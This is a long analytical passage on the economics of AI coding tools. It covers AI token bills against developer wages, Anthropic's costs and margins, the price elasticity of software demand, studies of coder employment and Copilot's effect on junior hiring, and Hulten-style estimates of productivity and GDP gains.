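At most of these companies, AI spending is still far too small to have replaced much of the wage bill, but that could change quickly. In March 2026, Jellyfish saw the first users spend more on tokens in a month than a junior developer earns. Gartner (2026), a business and technology research company, predicts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028.

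That forecast looks too high for a typical company. Starting from $13 a day, the bill would have to rise about 45-fold to match median pay. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that token consumption will rise 24-fold by 2030, but notes that token prices have been falling by 90% a year. If a company used 24 times as many tokens and each cost 90% less, its bill would rise only 2.4-fold. But companies have tended to move to more expensive models and longer tasks as prices fall, so falling prices don't guarantee a manageable bill.

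### Where the AI bill goes

Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing shows revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is $68 billion at an annual rate, more than a quarter of the roughly $255 billion that US developers and testers earn. But Anthropic has customers around the world who use its models for many things besides code, so only part of this money could have come from US software budgets.

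Adding up the revenue of all AI companies would also count some payments twice. GitHub sells Copilot to companies and runs it partly on other firms' models, so money from one subscription can appear in the revenue of both GitHub and the model's developer.

Sacra, which researches private companies, calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue went on computing. All other expenses took roughly 45 cents, including 12 cents in charges for matching employees' donations, leaving an operating loss of about 3 cents.

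Some of this money becomes wages again. Tunguz, citing Goldman Sachs, says companies like Anthropic spend about 2.3 times as much on computing as on staff. If that ratio held in the third quarter, about 25 cents of each dollar went to Anthropic's staff. The suppliers of computing also pay engineers and builders. So when a company moves a dollar from its developers to an AI provider, labour income across the economy falls by less than a dollar.

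### If investors pay part of the bill

AI providers might be selling tokens below cost to win customers. In that case a company could save money by switching to AI even though the switch makes the economy poorer.

Suppose the AI provider in the ten-developer example charges $0.3 million for a service that uses $0.5 million of resources. The company saves $0.7 million and the provider's investors lose $0.2 million. If the five freed developers find equally productive work, real output therefore rises by only $0.5 million. If the service used $1.2 million of resources instead, the company would still save $0.7 million, but investors would lose $0.9 million and real output would fall by $0.2 million.

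The income side of the national accounts should include both the customer's higher profit and the provider's loss. A survey of satisfied customers covers only the profit. Once investors stop covering the loss, the provider has to raise its price. At full cost, the company would keep the tool in the case with $0.5 million of resources but go back to hiring developers in the case with $1.2 million.

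It also matters which costs the price fails to cover. If it doesn't cover the cost of running the model, every extra use adds to the loss. If it covers running costs but not training, investors are financing something closer to R&D. Because the training has already happened, serving one more customer uses only electricity and computer time, which the price covers. Using the model therefore isn't wasteful, though investors may still lose their money.

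PitchBook argues that the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving customers, and that private lenders fund the gap. Anthropic, by contrast, had an operating loss of only $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Its quarterly growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in that period, so customers covered around 96% of its operating costs. Its net loss was far larger, but mostly because the company had to revalue financing instruments such as convertible notes, which is unrelated to the cost of tokens.

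Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. On average, therefore, investors have paid for very little of its customers' use so far. Anthropic could still be selling individual subscriptions at a loss, with other customers making up the difference.

Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, cites a much higher profit margin, 85%, to dispute the view that AI companies sell tokens at a loss. That margin must exclude much of Anthropic's computing costs, since computing and infrastructure together took more than half of third-quarter revenue. It may still be a reasonable guide to the cost of serving one more customer.

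The price of computing could rise or fall. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If competition keeps pushing prices down, more of the saving will go to companies that use AI, and Anthropic's investors will bear more of the risk from its spending commitments.

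### How demand determines developers' pay

When software gets cheaper, buyers want more of it. How much more determines whether total spending on software rises or falls. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant $\varepsilon$, then

$\dfrac{Q_1}{Q_0} = \left(\dfrac{P_1}{P_0}\right)^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad \dfrac{P_1 Q_1}{P_0 Q_0} = \left(\dfrac{P_1}{P_0}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$

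where $P$ is the price, $Q$ the quantity, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. When the price falls, spending rises if $\varepsilon$ is above one and falls if it is below one.

Developers' pay has a higher hurdle, because AI takes part of the spending. Take the ten-developer system again, but with an AI bill of $0.33 million, so that its cost falls by exactly a third, from $2.0 million to $1.33 million. Each system now needs $1.0 million of developers' pay instead of $2.0 million. If buyers get the full saving and developers' salaries stay the same, demand leads to these totals for every system that buyers used to order:

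| Elasticity | Software bought | Total spending | Developers' pay | AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | $1.33m | $1.00m | $0.33m |
| 0.5 | +22% | $1.63m | $1.22m | $0.41m |
| 1 | +50% | $2.00m | $1.50m | $0.50m |
| 1.5 | +84% | $2.45m | $1.84m | $0.61m |
| 1.71 | +100% | $2.67m | $2.00m | $0.67m |
| 2 | +125% | $3.00m | $2.25m | $0.75m |

Total spending rises once the elasticity is above 1, but developers' pay doesn't recover until it reaches 1.71. Between those values, the software business grows while its developers collectively earn less. The general threshold is

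$\varepsilon^{*} = \dfrac{\ln \lambda}{\ln (P_1/P_0)}$

where $\lambda$ is the labour each system needs after the change, as a fraction of what it needed before. Here $\lambda$ is one half.

The threshold depends heavily on who keeps the saving. If software sellers lower their prices by only 20% and keep the rest as profit, developers' pay rises only if the elasticity is above 3.1. If AI were free and competition forced sellers to pass on the entire saving, the price would fall by half and an elasticity of 1 would be enough.

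A low elasticity is worse for developers than for GDP, because real output can still grow if displaced developers find other productive work.

### Bessen's case for elastic demand

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, argues that demand has been elastic enough so far. The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. (The BLS profile of the occupation gives 1.9 million jobs, including testers, probably because it uses a different survey.)

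Bessen measures developers' productivity by dividing the real output of software by the number of developers. Productivity grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Real software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers even though each produced more. Output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025 without reducing the number of jobs, and Bessen sees little reason why a further 50% increase from AI would reduce it.

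Growing output doesn't show that demand is elastic, though. The official software price index fell by only 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022. If lower prices had caused all of the 9.3% growth, the elasticity would have been about five, which seems implausible. Much of the growth must have come from other changes, such as smartphones and cloud computing giving people new uses for software. Those changes would have created jobs regardless of developers' productivity, and Bessen doesn't estimate an elasticity that excludes their effect.

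Productivity growth also depends on the deflator, so an error of one percentage point in the annual change in software prices shifts measured growth by one point. The speed-up is only 2.1 points and is based on three years of data. Bessen calls it "only suggestive".

Another problem with the measure is that it doesn't subtract what companies spend on AI. When the ten-developer company replaces five people with $1.0 million of AI, it still spends $2.0 million on the same system. With a flat price index, output per developer doubles from $200,000 to $400,000, even though the company has only shifted costs. AI bills were probably too small before 2026 for this to explain much of the speed-up, because many companies in DX's poll paid a few hundred dollars per developer in 2025. It would matter much more if bills grew to a large fraction of pay.

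Bessen also thinks demand could eventually be satisfied. As cloth became much cheaper during the 19th century, people bought so much more of it that textile employment grew for decades. By the mid-20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts no longer raised demand enough to maintain employment.

### Slower growth in coding jobs

Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) reach a less optimistic conclusion in *AI and Coder Employment*, which covers a broader group of workers. They used a government database of occupational skills to identify jobs that depend heavily on programming. These "coders" include software developers, database administrators and some scientists, and make up about 3.7% of US employment. Their number grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT, and annual growth was 3.9 percentage points lower afterwards.

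Many things besides AI changed in 2022. Interest rates rose, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. To account for these changes, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. That estimate falls when software companies shrink. Actual coder employment fell behind the estimate by an extra 3.2 points a year after ChatGPT's release, so employers seem to have reduced the share of coders in their workforces.

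Over three years, a gap of about 3% a year adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto say this doesn't mean that half a million jobs were eliminated. The number of coders kept growing, and many people who would have become coders presumably found other work, possibly in management jobs that now involve some coding.

Cash machines had a similar effect on bank tellers. The number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980, but it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank jobs. An occupation's share of its industry's jobs can fall without the occupation shrinking, especially if the same technology helps the industry expand. Crane and Soto control for any such expansion, so their estimate is weak evidence about total demand for software.

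The evidence that AI caused the gap is only moderately strong. Jobs with little exposure to AI mostly showed no comparable slowdown, which supports the AI explanation. But a statistical test detects a sudden change in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the gap became large only in mid-2024. A US tax change in 2022 also made software development more expensive by forcing companies to spread their deductions for it over several years. About half of Crane and Soto's estimates lose statistical significance when they define coders more narrowly or more broadly.

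They find no break in coders' average wages around 2022. That may partly reflect a change in who has these jobs. If companies hire fewer juniors, the average worker becomes more experienced, so average pay can hold steady even if pay for a given level of experience falls.

### Fewer junior hires at firms with Copilot

Raymond and Dillon (2026) isolate the effect of an AI tool more cleanly in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of the US programming workforce and already used GitHub to manage their code. The dates of these firms' regular contract reviews with GitHub were set before it launched the enterprise version of Copilot in January 2023. A review was a convenient time to buy Copilot, so firms with earlier reviews tended to adopt it sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

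A year after its review, a firm was 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. It also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers per month. That average includes the many firms whose review didn't change whether they had Copilot. Adjusting for them, much as Cui and colleagues adjusted for low uptake, gives a 29% fall in quarterly hiring at firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. The confidence interval is very wide, from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

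Raymond and Dillon's conference slides from July 2026 show an earlier version of the same study, covering 5,425 firms. In the slides, monthly data showed a 36% fall in technical hiring, and the comparable monthly figure in the November paper is 34%. The estimated fall in hiring of junior software engineers was 45% in the slides and about 40% in the paper.

Junior hiring fell, but hiring of experienced software engineers showed no detectable change, and neither did hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers, whose jobs involve less coding. Firms did become choosier about experienced engineers. Among those they hired, about 1.3 more years had passed since their first degree, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points.

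Two further checks make a general hiring freeze a less likely explanation. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help Microsoft sell it.

Existing employees seem to have kept their jobs. Raymond and Dillon found no significant rise in departures and can rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Total technical headcount was 1.6% lower after a year, which is also within the margin of error. The average firm had 823 technical workers, so a 7.6% drop in hiring meant about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of that workforce. If those jobs paid average wages, the saving would roughly equal an AI bill of $13 a day per developer, although these firms were using an older tool.

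Juniors bore much of the adjustment, even though Cui and colleagues found in a trial at Microsoft that less experienced developers gained the most from Copilot. Raymond and Dillon suggest that this is because junior jobs consist largely of well-defined coding tasks, which an experienced engineer can now give to AI. Senior engineers combine coding with design and coordination, which are harder to hand over. Across all software engineering jobs, coding made up only 47% of the responsibilities in job descriptions from before Copilot.

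Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, generalise this argument. They divide software development into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and think AI compresses only the second stage. In their view, better models alone won't remove the need for people in the other two. Firms that stop training juniors may eventually run short of people who can do that work, a risk that Raymond and Dillon also raise.

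Lower hiring doesn't reveal whether these firms produced more software. Raymond and Dillon split the change in a firm's demand for a given kind of worker into three parts:

$\Delta \ln L = \Delta \ln T + \Delta \ln m - \Delta \ln a$

Here $L$ is the labour the firm needs from that group, $T$ the total amount of software work, $m$ the group's share of it, and $a$ the number of tasks each worker completes. If a firm takes on 10% more work and its workers become 25% more productive, it needs 12% fewer of them. It also needs 12% fewer if the amount of work stays flat and productivity rises by about 14%. Raymond and Dillon observe only $L$, so their results are compatible with both growth and cost shifting. Managers may also have cut hiring because they expected productivity gains that had not yet occurred.

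Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, but Raymond and Dillon attribute only 10% to 51% of that fall to Copilot. The 51% estimate assumes that every adopter reacted as strongly as the firms that adopted because of a review.

### The US labour share

If AI is moving income from workers to owners on a large scale, the labour share should fall, and it has been falling. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income is the total income earned from production in the country and in principle equals GDP.

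Software developers' pay is too small to explain much of the fall in labor's share. Even a fall of 0.4 percentage points, from 50.0% to 49.6%, would require US developers and testers to lose about half their combined pay. Neither Crane and Soto nor Raymond and Dillon found a loss close to that size, and Bessen counts more developers than ever.

AI could also lower the labour share without any developer losing pay, by adding to profits elsewhere. If national income rises from $100 to $110 and workers' pay from $50 to $54, the labour share falls from 50% to 49.1%, but workers earn 8% more. The share also depends on profits and wages in every other industry, and on how much income goes to replacing worn-out equipment. To isolate AI coding's effect on the labour share, economists would need to know the pay, AI bills and profits of the companies that make and use software, and what those companies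 would have earned without AI.

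## Estimating the effect on the whole economy

National income figures combine the effect of AI coding with everything else that changes wages and profits. To estimate its effect on growth, economists therefore usually start with the size of an activity, estimate how much cheaper AI makes it, and calculate what that saving is worth to the whole economy.

Suppose an activity produces $q$ units a year at a cost of $c$ each, and a new tool cuts the cost by a fraction $s$. The same output then takes resources worth $scq$ less. If people and machines earn about what they could produce elsewhere, the freed resources will produce $scq$ worth of other things. Dividing by GDP, $Y$, gives

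$\dfrac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx \dfrac{cq}{Y} \times s$

In a simple form of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, the gain in the economy's TFP equals an activity's share of GDP times its proportional cost saving. In the toy economy of 100 people, software made up 10% of GDP and AI halved its cost, so the rule gives a gain of 5%. This matches the gain in the case where the freed programmers produced something else.

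We can apply the rule without knowing where the freed workers go. In a competitive economy, the last hour of work is worth about the same in every industry, so for a small change it hardly matters whether those workers write more software or teach. But an activity's share has to include what it sells to other firms, because a cheaper input saves money for every firm that buys it.

### A rough figure for software

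In *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) try to estimate AI's effect on the economy through the "software engineering channel". Hulten's theorem gives a rough estimate of this effect.

Software was 3.6% of GDP in 2023, according to Fleming, and we assume its whole cost is labour. The GitHub study found 180% more commits with all three generations of AI tools, so each commit takes 1/2.8 as much labour as before, or 64% less. Multiplying 64% by 3.6% gives a gain of 2.3% of GDP. The same study found only 30% more releases, which means 23% less labour per release and a gain of 0.8% of GDP.

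Releases are the better guide, since a commit that never reaches a user is worth nothing. But both results are probably too high. At 2025 GDP, 0.8% comes to about $255 billion, as much as all US software developers and testers earn. A 23% saving on coding could be worth that much only if people in other occupations did most of the country's coding, or if AI saved money on much more than pay.

The main reason is the 3.6% figure, which is best read as a generous upper estimate. Businesses' actual spending on software investment is about 2.5% of GDP, and the wage bill of developers and testers is 0.8%. Neither is clearly the right base, because investment leaves out maintenance and the wage bill leaves out scientists and analysts who write code. Daniotti and colleagues' estimates of US spending on coding labour range from 1.3% of GDP, the low end in their preprint, to about 3.5%, the high end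 in *Science*.

The table also includes the 14% rise in resolved issues from Chen and Stratton's revised paper. That figure is an average over everybody at a firm.

| Measure of output | Increase | Labour saved per unit | Gain if software is 3.6% of GDP | If 2.5% | If 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits on GitHub | 180% | 64% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Releases on GitHub | 30% | 23% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
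| Resolved issues inside firms | 14% | 12% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Daniotti and colleagues used the same rule when they multiplied a percentage gain by a wage bill. Even the higher estimate in their preprint is only 0.2% to 0.3% of GDP.

As tools improve, the same increase in output also saves less labour, because total savings cannot exceed 100%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 40%, that adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and that autonomous agents brought it to 180%. These increases cut the labour per commit by 29%, 58% and 64%. The step from 140% to 180% therefore adds only 0.2% of GDP, even with software at 3.6% of GDP.

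### Subtracting the AI bill

These gains are gross. If each developer produces a fraction $g$ more and the AI bill per developer is a fraction $b$ of pay, the net cost saving is

$s = 1 - \dfrac{1+b}{1+g}$

The saving disappears when $b$ equals $g$, so a company whose developers produce 30% more can spend up to 30% of their pay on AI before it loses money. At the median pay of $134,040, that is about $40,000 a year per developer, or $175 per working day. The table shows the gain in GDP, again with software at 3.6%.

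| AI bill per developer | Gain if output per developer rises 30% | Gain if it rises 180% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 2% of pay (about $13 a day) | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 20% of pay | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 100% of pay | –1.9% | 1.0% |

At $13 a day, the bill barely matters. At 20% of pay, which is close to what the heaviest-spending 6% of companies in Gartner's survey reported, it uses up two-thirds of the gain based on releases. And if Gartner is right that coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, AI would have to more than double finished output just to break even. (As in the ten-developer example, the true gain is larger if the bill includes a profit markup and smaller if the provider sells below cost.)

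A 0.8% gain in GDP spread over ten years adds 0.08 percentage points a year to growth, and a 2.3% gain adds 0.23 points. After that, growth returns to its old rate, but GDP stays higher. BEA recently revised its estimate of growth in a single quarter from 1.5% to 2.2%, so an extra 0.08 points a year would be too small to see in the headline figures. Once complete, the 0.8% gain would still add a quarter of a trillion dollars a year to GDP at today's prices.

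### Large changes and bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is exact only for tiny changes, and a 64% fall in cost isn't tiny. As software gets cheaper, the economy uses more of it, and the value of the extra software depends on how well it can stand in for other things. A standard formula for the gain, when people can move freely between software and other work, is

$G = \left[\theta A^{\sigma-1} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$

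where $G$ is the factor by which total output grows, $\theta$ is software's initial share (3.6%), $A$ is the factor by which productivity in software rises, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else. (It differs a little from the formula for a single stage of software production because that one held the effort at the stage fixed.)

| Elasticity of substitution | Software 2.8 times as productive | 10 times as productive | Software costs nothing |
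|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 8.6% | no limit |
| 2 | 6.5% | 32% | no limit |

With an elasticity of zero, a hospital needs a fixed amount of software per patient and has no use for more. The gain is then close to the simple rule's 2.3%, and even free software adds only 3.7%. With an elasticity of 2, the gain is 6.5% when productivity is 2.8 times as high, the same as if all the extra software were valued at its old price.

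For the improvements that researchers have measured, the estimated effect ranges from 2.4% to 6.5%, depending on the elasticity. This range is no wider than the difference between results based on commits and results based on releases. The choice of elasticity becomes decisive only if coding keeps getting much cheaper. People could agree on everything about the tools and still disagree about whether AI coding will transform the economy or add a few percent, because they assume different values of $\sigma$.

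*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in the economy. The paper notes that published estimates range from below one to above one, and that some economists assume a value below 0.5. If 0.5 is about right for software too, cheaper coding could never add more than 7.6% of GDP in this way.

### Market power and idle workers

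Hulten's theorem assumes that firms sell at cost. If software sellers charge 25% more than their costs, sales of 3.6% of GDP take only 2.9% of GDP in resources. A 23% saving then frees 0.7% of GDP, not 0.8%, so the theorem overstates the gain. It understates the gain if AI leads sellers to supply more software. When prices are above cost, some buyers go without programs they value at more than the cost of making them, so each extra program adds more than the theorem implies.

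Idle workers are a bigger problem, because the whole gain comes from what freed workers do next. If half of them find no other work, the 0.8% gain falls to 0.4%. If none of them find work, no gain offsets the AI bill, and GDP falls. Employment figures suggest the United States is far from that case. Bessen counted more developers than ever in February 2026, and Crane and Soto found that coding jobs were growing more slowly but had not collapsed. But the gain also shrinks when people who would have become programmers take less productive jobs instead, and unemployment figures don't include them.

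### More software in every industry

So far the calculation has covered only the cost of making software. Cheaper software should also lead hospitals, banks and factories to use more of it, which raises their workers' output per hour. The growth-accounting equation can quantify this effect, called capital deepening, once software is counted separately from other capital.

Suppose output depends on software $S$, other capital $O$ and hours worked $H$:

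$Y = A\, S^{\alpha_S}\, O^{\alpha_O}\, H^{1-\alpha_S-\alpha_O}$

Dividing by hours, taking logarithms and looking at the change over time gives

$g_{Y/H} = \alpha_S\, g_{S/H} + \alpha_O\, g_{O/H} + g_A$

Each type of capital contributes its growth per hour times its share of national income. Nobody observes the income a bank earns from its own loan system, so software's share, $\alpha_S$, has to be estimated. Software wears out or goes out of date within a few years, so firms have to earn back each year roughly what they spend on it. Software's share of spending is therefore a reasonable estimate of $\alpha_S$, although *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) warns that cloud delivery makes it unclear which spending counts as capital.

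If software becomes 23% cheaper and firms spend the same amount on it as before, they get 30% more of it. If that increase happens over ten years, software per hour worked grows by an extra 2.7% a year. Multiplying this by the same 3.6% as before, for comparison, gives about 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Adding the 0.08 points from the earlier saving in making software brings the total to a little under 0.2 points.

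| Over ten years, before the AI bill | Cheaper production of software | More software in use | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on releases, software 2.5% of GDP | 0.06 points | 0.07 points | 0.12 points |
| Based on releases, software 3.6% of GDP | 0.08 points | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |
| Based on commits, software 3.6% of GDP | 0.23 points | 0.39 points | 0.62 points |

The total applies only if the developers keep writing software. Developers who move to other work, such as designing bridges, still produce something, so the first column still applies. But they no longer add to the stock of software, so the figures in the second column fall.

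Adding the columns is correct for GDP, which counts a program as investment when someone writes it and then counts what it helps produce. But the sum overstates the effect on living standards. A scheduling system is useful to a hospital only because it helps treat patients, and much of the extra investment will go into replacing software that becomes obsolete.

The second column also assumes that each extra program is as useful as the ones firms already have. Use of new apps was flat in the GitHub study, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, although those apps were mostly consumer products.

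But higher output usually leads firms to buy more buildings and machines as well, which raises the estimate. If all other capital eventually grows in line with output and workers receive 60% of income, the contribution from extra software has to be divided by 0.6, so it goes from 0.10 points to about 0.16.

Models of the whole economy suggest that this kind of knock-on effect can be large. Lennox and Dixon (2026) simulate the long-run effect of generative AI on Australia, using a model with 45 industries and 97 occupations. Real GDP rises by 29.8% in their main simulation, but only about a third of that comes from higher productivity at individual tasks, so counting only the savings per task would give a gain of around 10%. The 29.8% figure covers every use of generative AI and is not tied to a date, so it is little help in estimating the gain from coding.

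### One formula, two forecasts

The best-known forecasts for AI as a whole extend Hulten's theorem from one activity to every task in the economy. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published such forecasts in 2024. They used the same formula:

$\text{TFP gain} = E \times P \times s \times \ell$

$E$ is the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, $P$ is the fraction of those tasks where using AI will be profitable, $s$ is the average saving in labour cost, and $\ell$ is labour's share of the cost. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out these inputs side by side.

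| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the formula multiplies the inputs, so the results differ tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, the exposed share accounts for almost half of this gap, and the share of tasks where using AI saves money accounts for another third. The amount saved per task, which most trials with developers measure, accounts for only about a sixth. Better trials of coding tools would therefore do little to settle this dispute.

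The formula also shows how small Acemoglu's forecast is. The product of the first two inputs implies that AI will perform tasks worth 4.6% of GDP, while software investment alone is 2.5% of GDP. If AI saved 23% of the labour cost of software, then using Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs, AI coding would raise TFP by 0.3%, almost half of what he expects from all uses of AI in ten years.

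Either the forecast is too low or the gains on GitHub won't extend to most of the country's developers, and probably both are true to some extent. Acemoglu made the forecast before coding agents came into wide use, and coding suits AI unusually well. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), Acemoglu separates "easy-to-learn" tasks, where somebody can check the result objectively, from "hard-to-learn" ones that need judgement about context. Writing a program to pass a set of tests is an example of the first kind, and deciding which program a hospital needs is an example of the second.

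Aghion and Bunel's inputs, by contrast, imply that AI will profitably take on tasks worth 30% of GDP within ten years. That would require rapid adoption far beyond software. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that adoption is growing rapidly but most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Benchmarks won't resolve the uncertainty about the inputs to these estimates either. The Federal Reserve points out that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model can complete real tasks at work. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can handle focuses on software engineering and machine learning, where AI is already strongest.

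The forecast in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) falls between the other two. Arnon estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP. In this forecast, it makes GDP 1.5% larger by 2035, almost 3% larger by 2055, and 3.7% larger by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks in the early 2030s and then fades to less than 0.04 percentage points. This pattern is typical of a one-off saving that takes time to spread.

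### What more extreme assumptions imply

In a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for AI's effects by 2030, without assigning them probabilities. Their inputs are similar to those of the 2024 forecasts, but Korinek and colleagues measure the saving as a fall in the logarithm of unit cost. A log fall of 0.3 is a 26% saving, and 0.8 is a 55% saving.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
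|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those instances that use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Log fall in cost per instance | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The simple rule, which multiplies the inputs by a labour share of 60%, gives a TFP gain of 14.4% in the extreme scenario, compared with 13.4% in the full model, according to the MIT Stone Center. Even when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, bottlenecks between tasks lower the simple rule's estimate by only about one percentage point. The choice of inputs affects the estimate far more than the choice between the simple rule and the full model.

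In every scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP. The number of people working doesn't rise in the model, so by the growth-accounting equation the difference has to come mainly from more capital. Forecasts of TFP and GDP therefore aren't interchangeable, and Acemoglu's 0.66% TFP forecast would look less pessimistic as a GDP figure.

The extreme scenario also combines growth with a shift of income. GDP ends up 32% higher than without AI, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a group would earn about 1% less than without AI. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% below their path without AI, while wages in all other jobs end up 34% above it.

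Even this scenario may overstate output for a given amount of disruption. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that unemployed people spend less, leading other firms to cut production, as happened in the last row of the toy economy. They also assume that a displaced worker who finds a job in another field immediately earns the going wage there.

GDP growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme scenario. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US real GDP per person won't grow by 15% in any year through 2033. They suggest thinking first about how rich the economy would become. Over 15 years, it would have to grow by 4.7% a year to double and by 16.6% a year to become ten times as rich. Their own baseline is growth of 4% to 5% a year, which they call massive.

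Moll and Imas don't dispute forecasts of rapid progress in AI, and think a capabilities explosion is already under way. But they argue that double-digit economic growth also requires several other things to happen at once: automation has to spread through the whole economy, people have to keep spending on the things AI makes cheap, and somebody has to buy the extra output. They suspect that many people in AI expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Software engineers can probably make this mistake more easily than anyone else.

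### Could faster coding speed up research?

All of these estimates would be too low if cheaper code led to faster discovery. Biologists, physicists and engineers write software to run simulations and analyse data, and AI researchers write it to build better AI. New ideas can raise productivity in every industry, so a modest improvement in research could eventually matter more than the savings on software. Daniotti and colleagues found that developers who used more AI also tried more new software libraries and new combinations of them. This is only limited evidence of faster discovery, because trying a new library is not itself a discovery.

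A common model of research, in the tradition that Korinek and colleagues follow, is

$g_A = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$

where $g_A$ is now the growth rate of the stock of ideas $A$, and $R$ is the amount of research. The constant $\delta$ sets the scale, $\lambda$ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose coding makes up a fifth of the cost of research and AI makes it free. If researchers need coding and everything else in fixed proportions, they can do 25% more research with the same budget. With $\lambda$ equal to one, a stock of ideas that used to grow by 1% a year now grows by 1.25%. After four years, it is about 1% larger than it would have been. If $\beta$ is 3, it eventually ends up about 8% larger, but getting halfway there takes around twenty years. Growth then returns to its old rate because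 the easier ideas have already been found.

Korinek and colleagues get a similar result from their fuller model. By 2030, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios. They call this surprising and attribute it partly to physical tasks that still limit research. For example, writing the analysis software faster doesn't shorten a medical trial, because researchers must still wait for the disease to respond.

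Weak links also kept most of the extra commits on GitHub from becoming releases, even though nearly every step from commit to release happens on a computer. A laboratory that also has to grow cells or build prototypes would presumably lose more of the gain.

The strongest reply concerns AI research, where better code can lead to better AI, which then writes better code. Suppose a new tool makes AI researchers 10% more productive, and their extra work improves the next tool enough to add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain is 20%. If each round added 90% as much as the one before, the total would be 100%, and if each added at least as much as the one before, the sum would grow without limit. Measuring only the first round therefore can't rule out such a feedback loop.

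Weak links make each round smaller. AI researchers need chips as well as code to run their experiments, and a coding agent can't build a chip factory. How much smaller each round gets depends on how well better ideas can make up for a shortage of chips, which is another elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they say the small effect they find is probably a lower bound. Their model also stops in 2030, too soon for most new ideas to have reached the factories and hospitals that would use them.

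## Separating data-centre spending from productivity gains

Chips and data centres already have a visible effect on US growth. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This counts as investment, so it can raise GDP even if no developer becomes more productive. Anyone looking for the effect of coding tools in the growth figures has to separate out this spending first.

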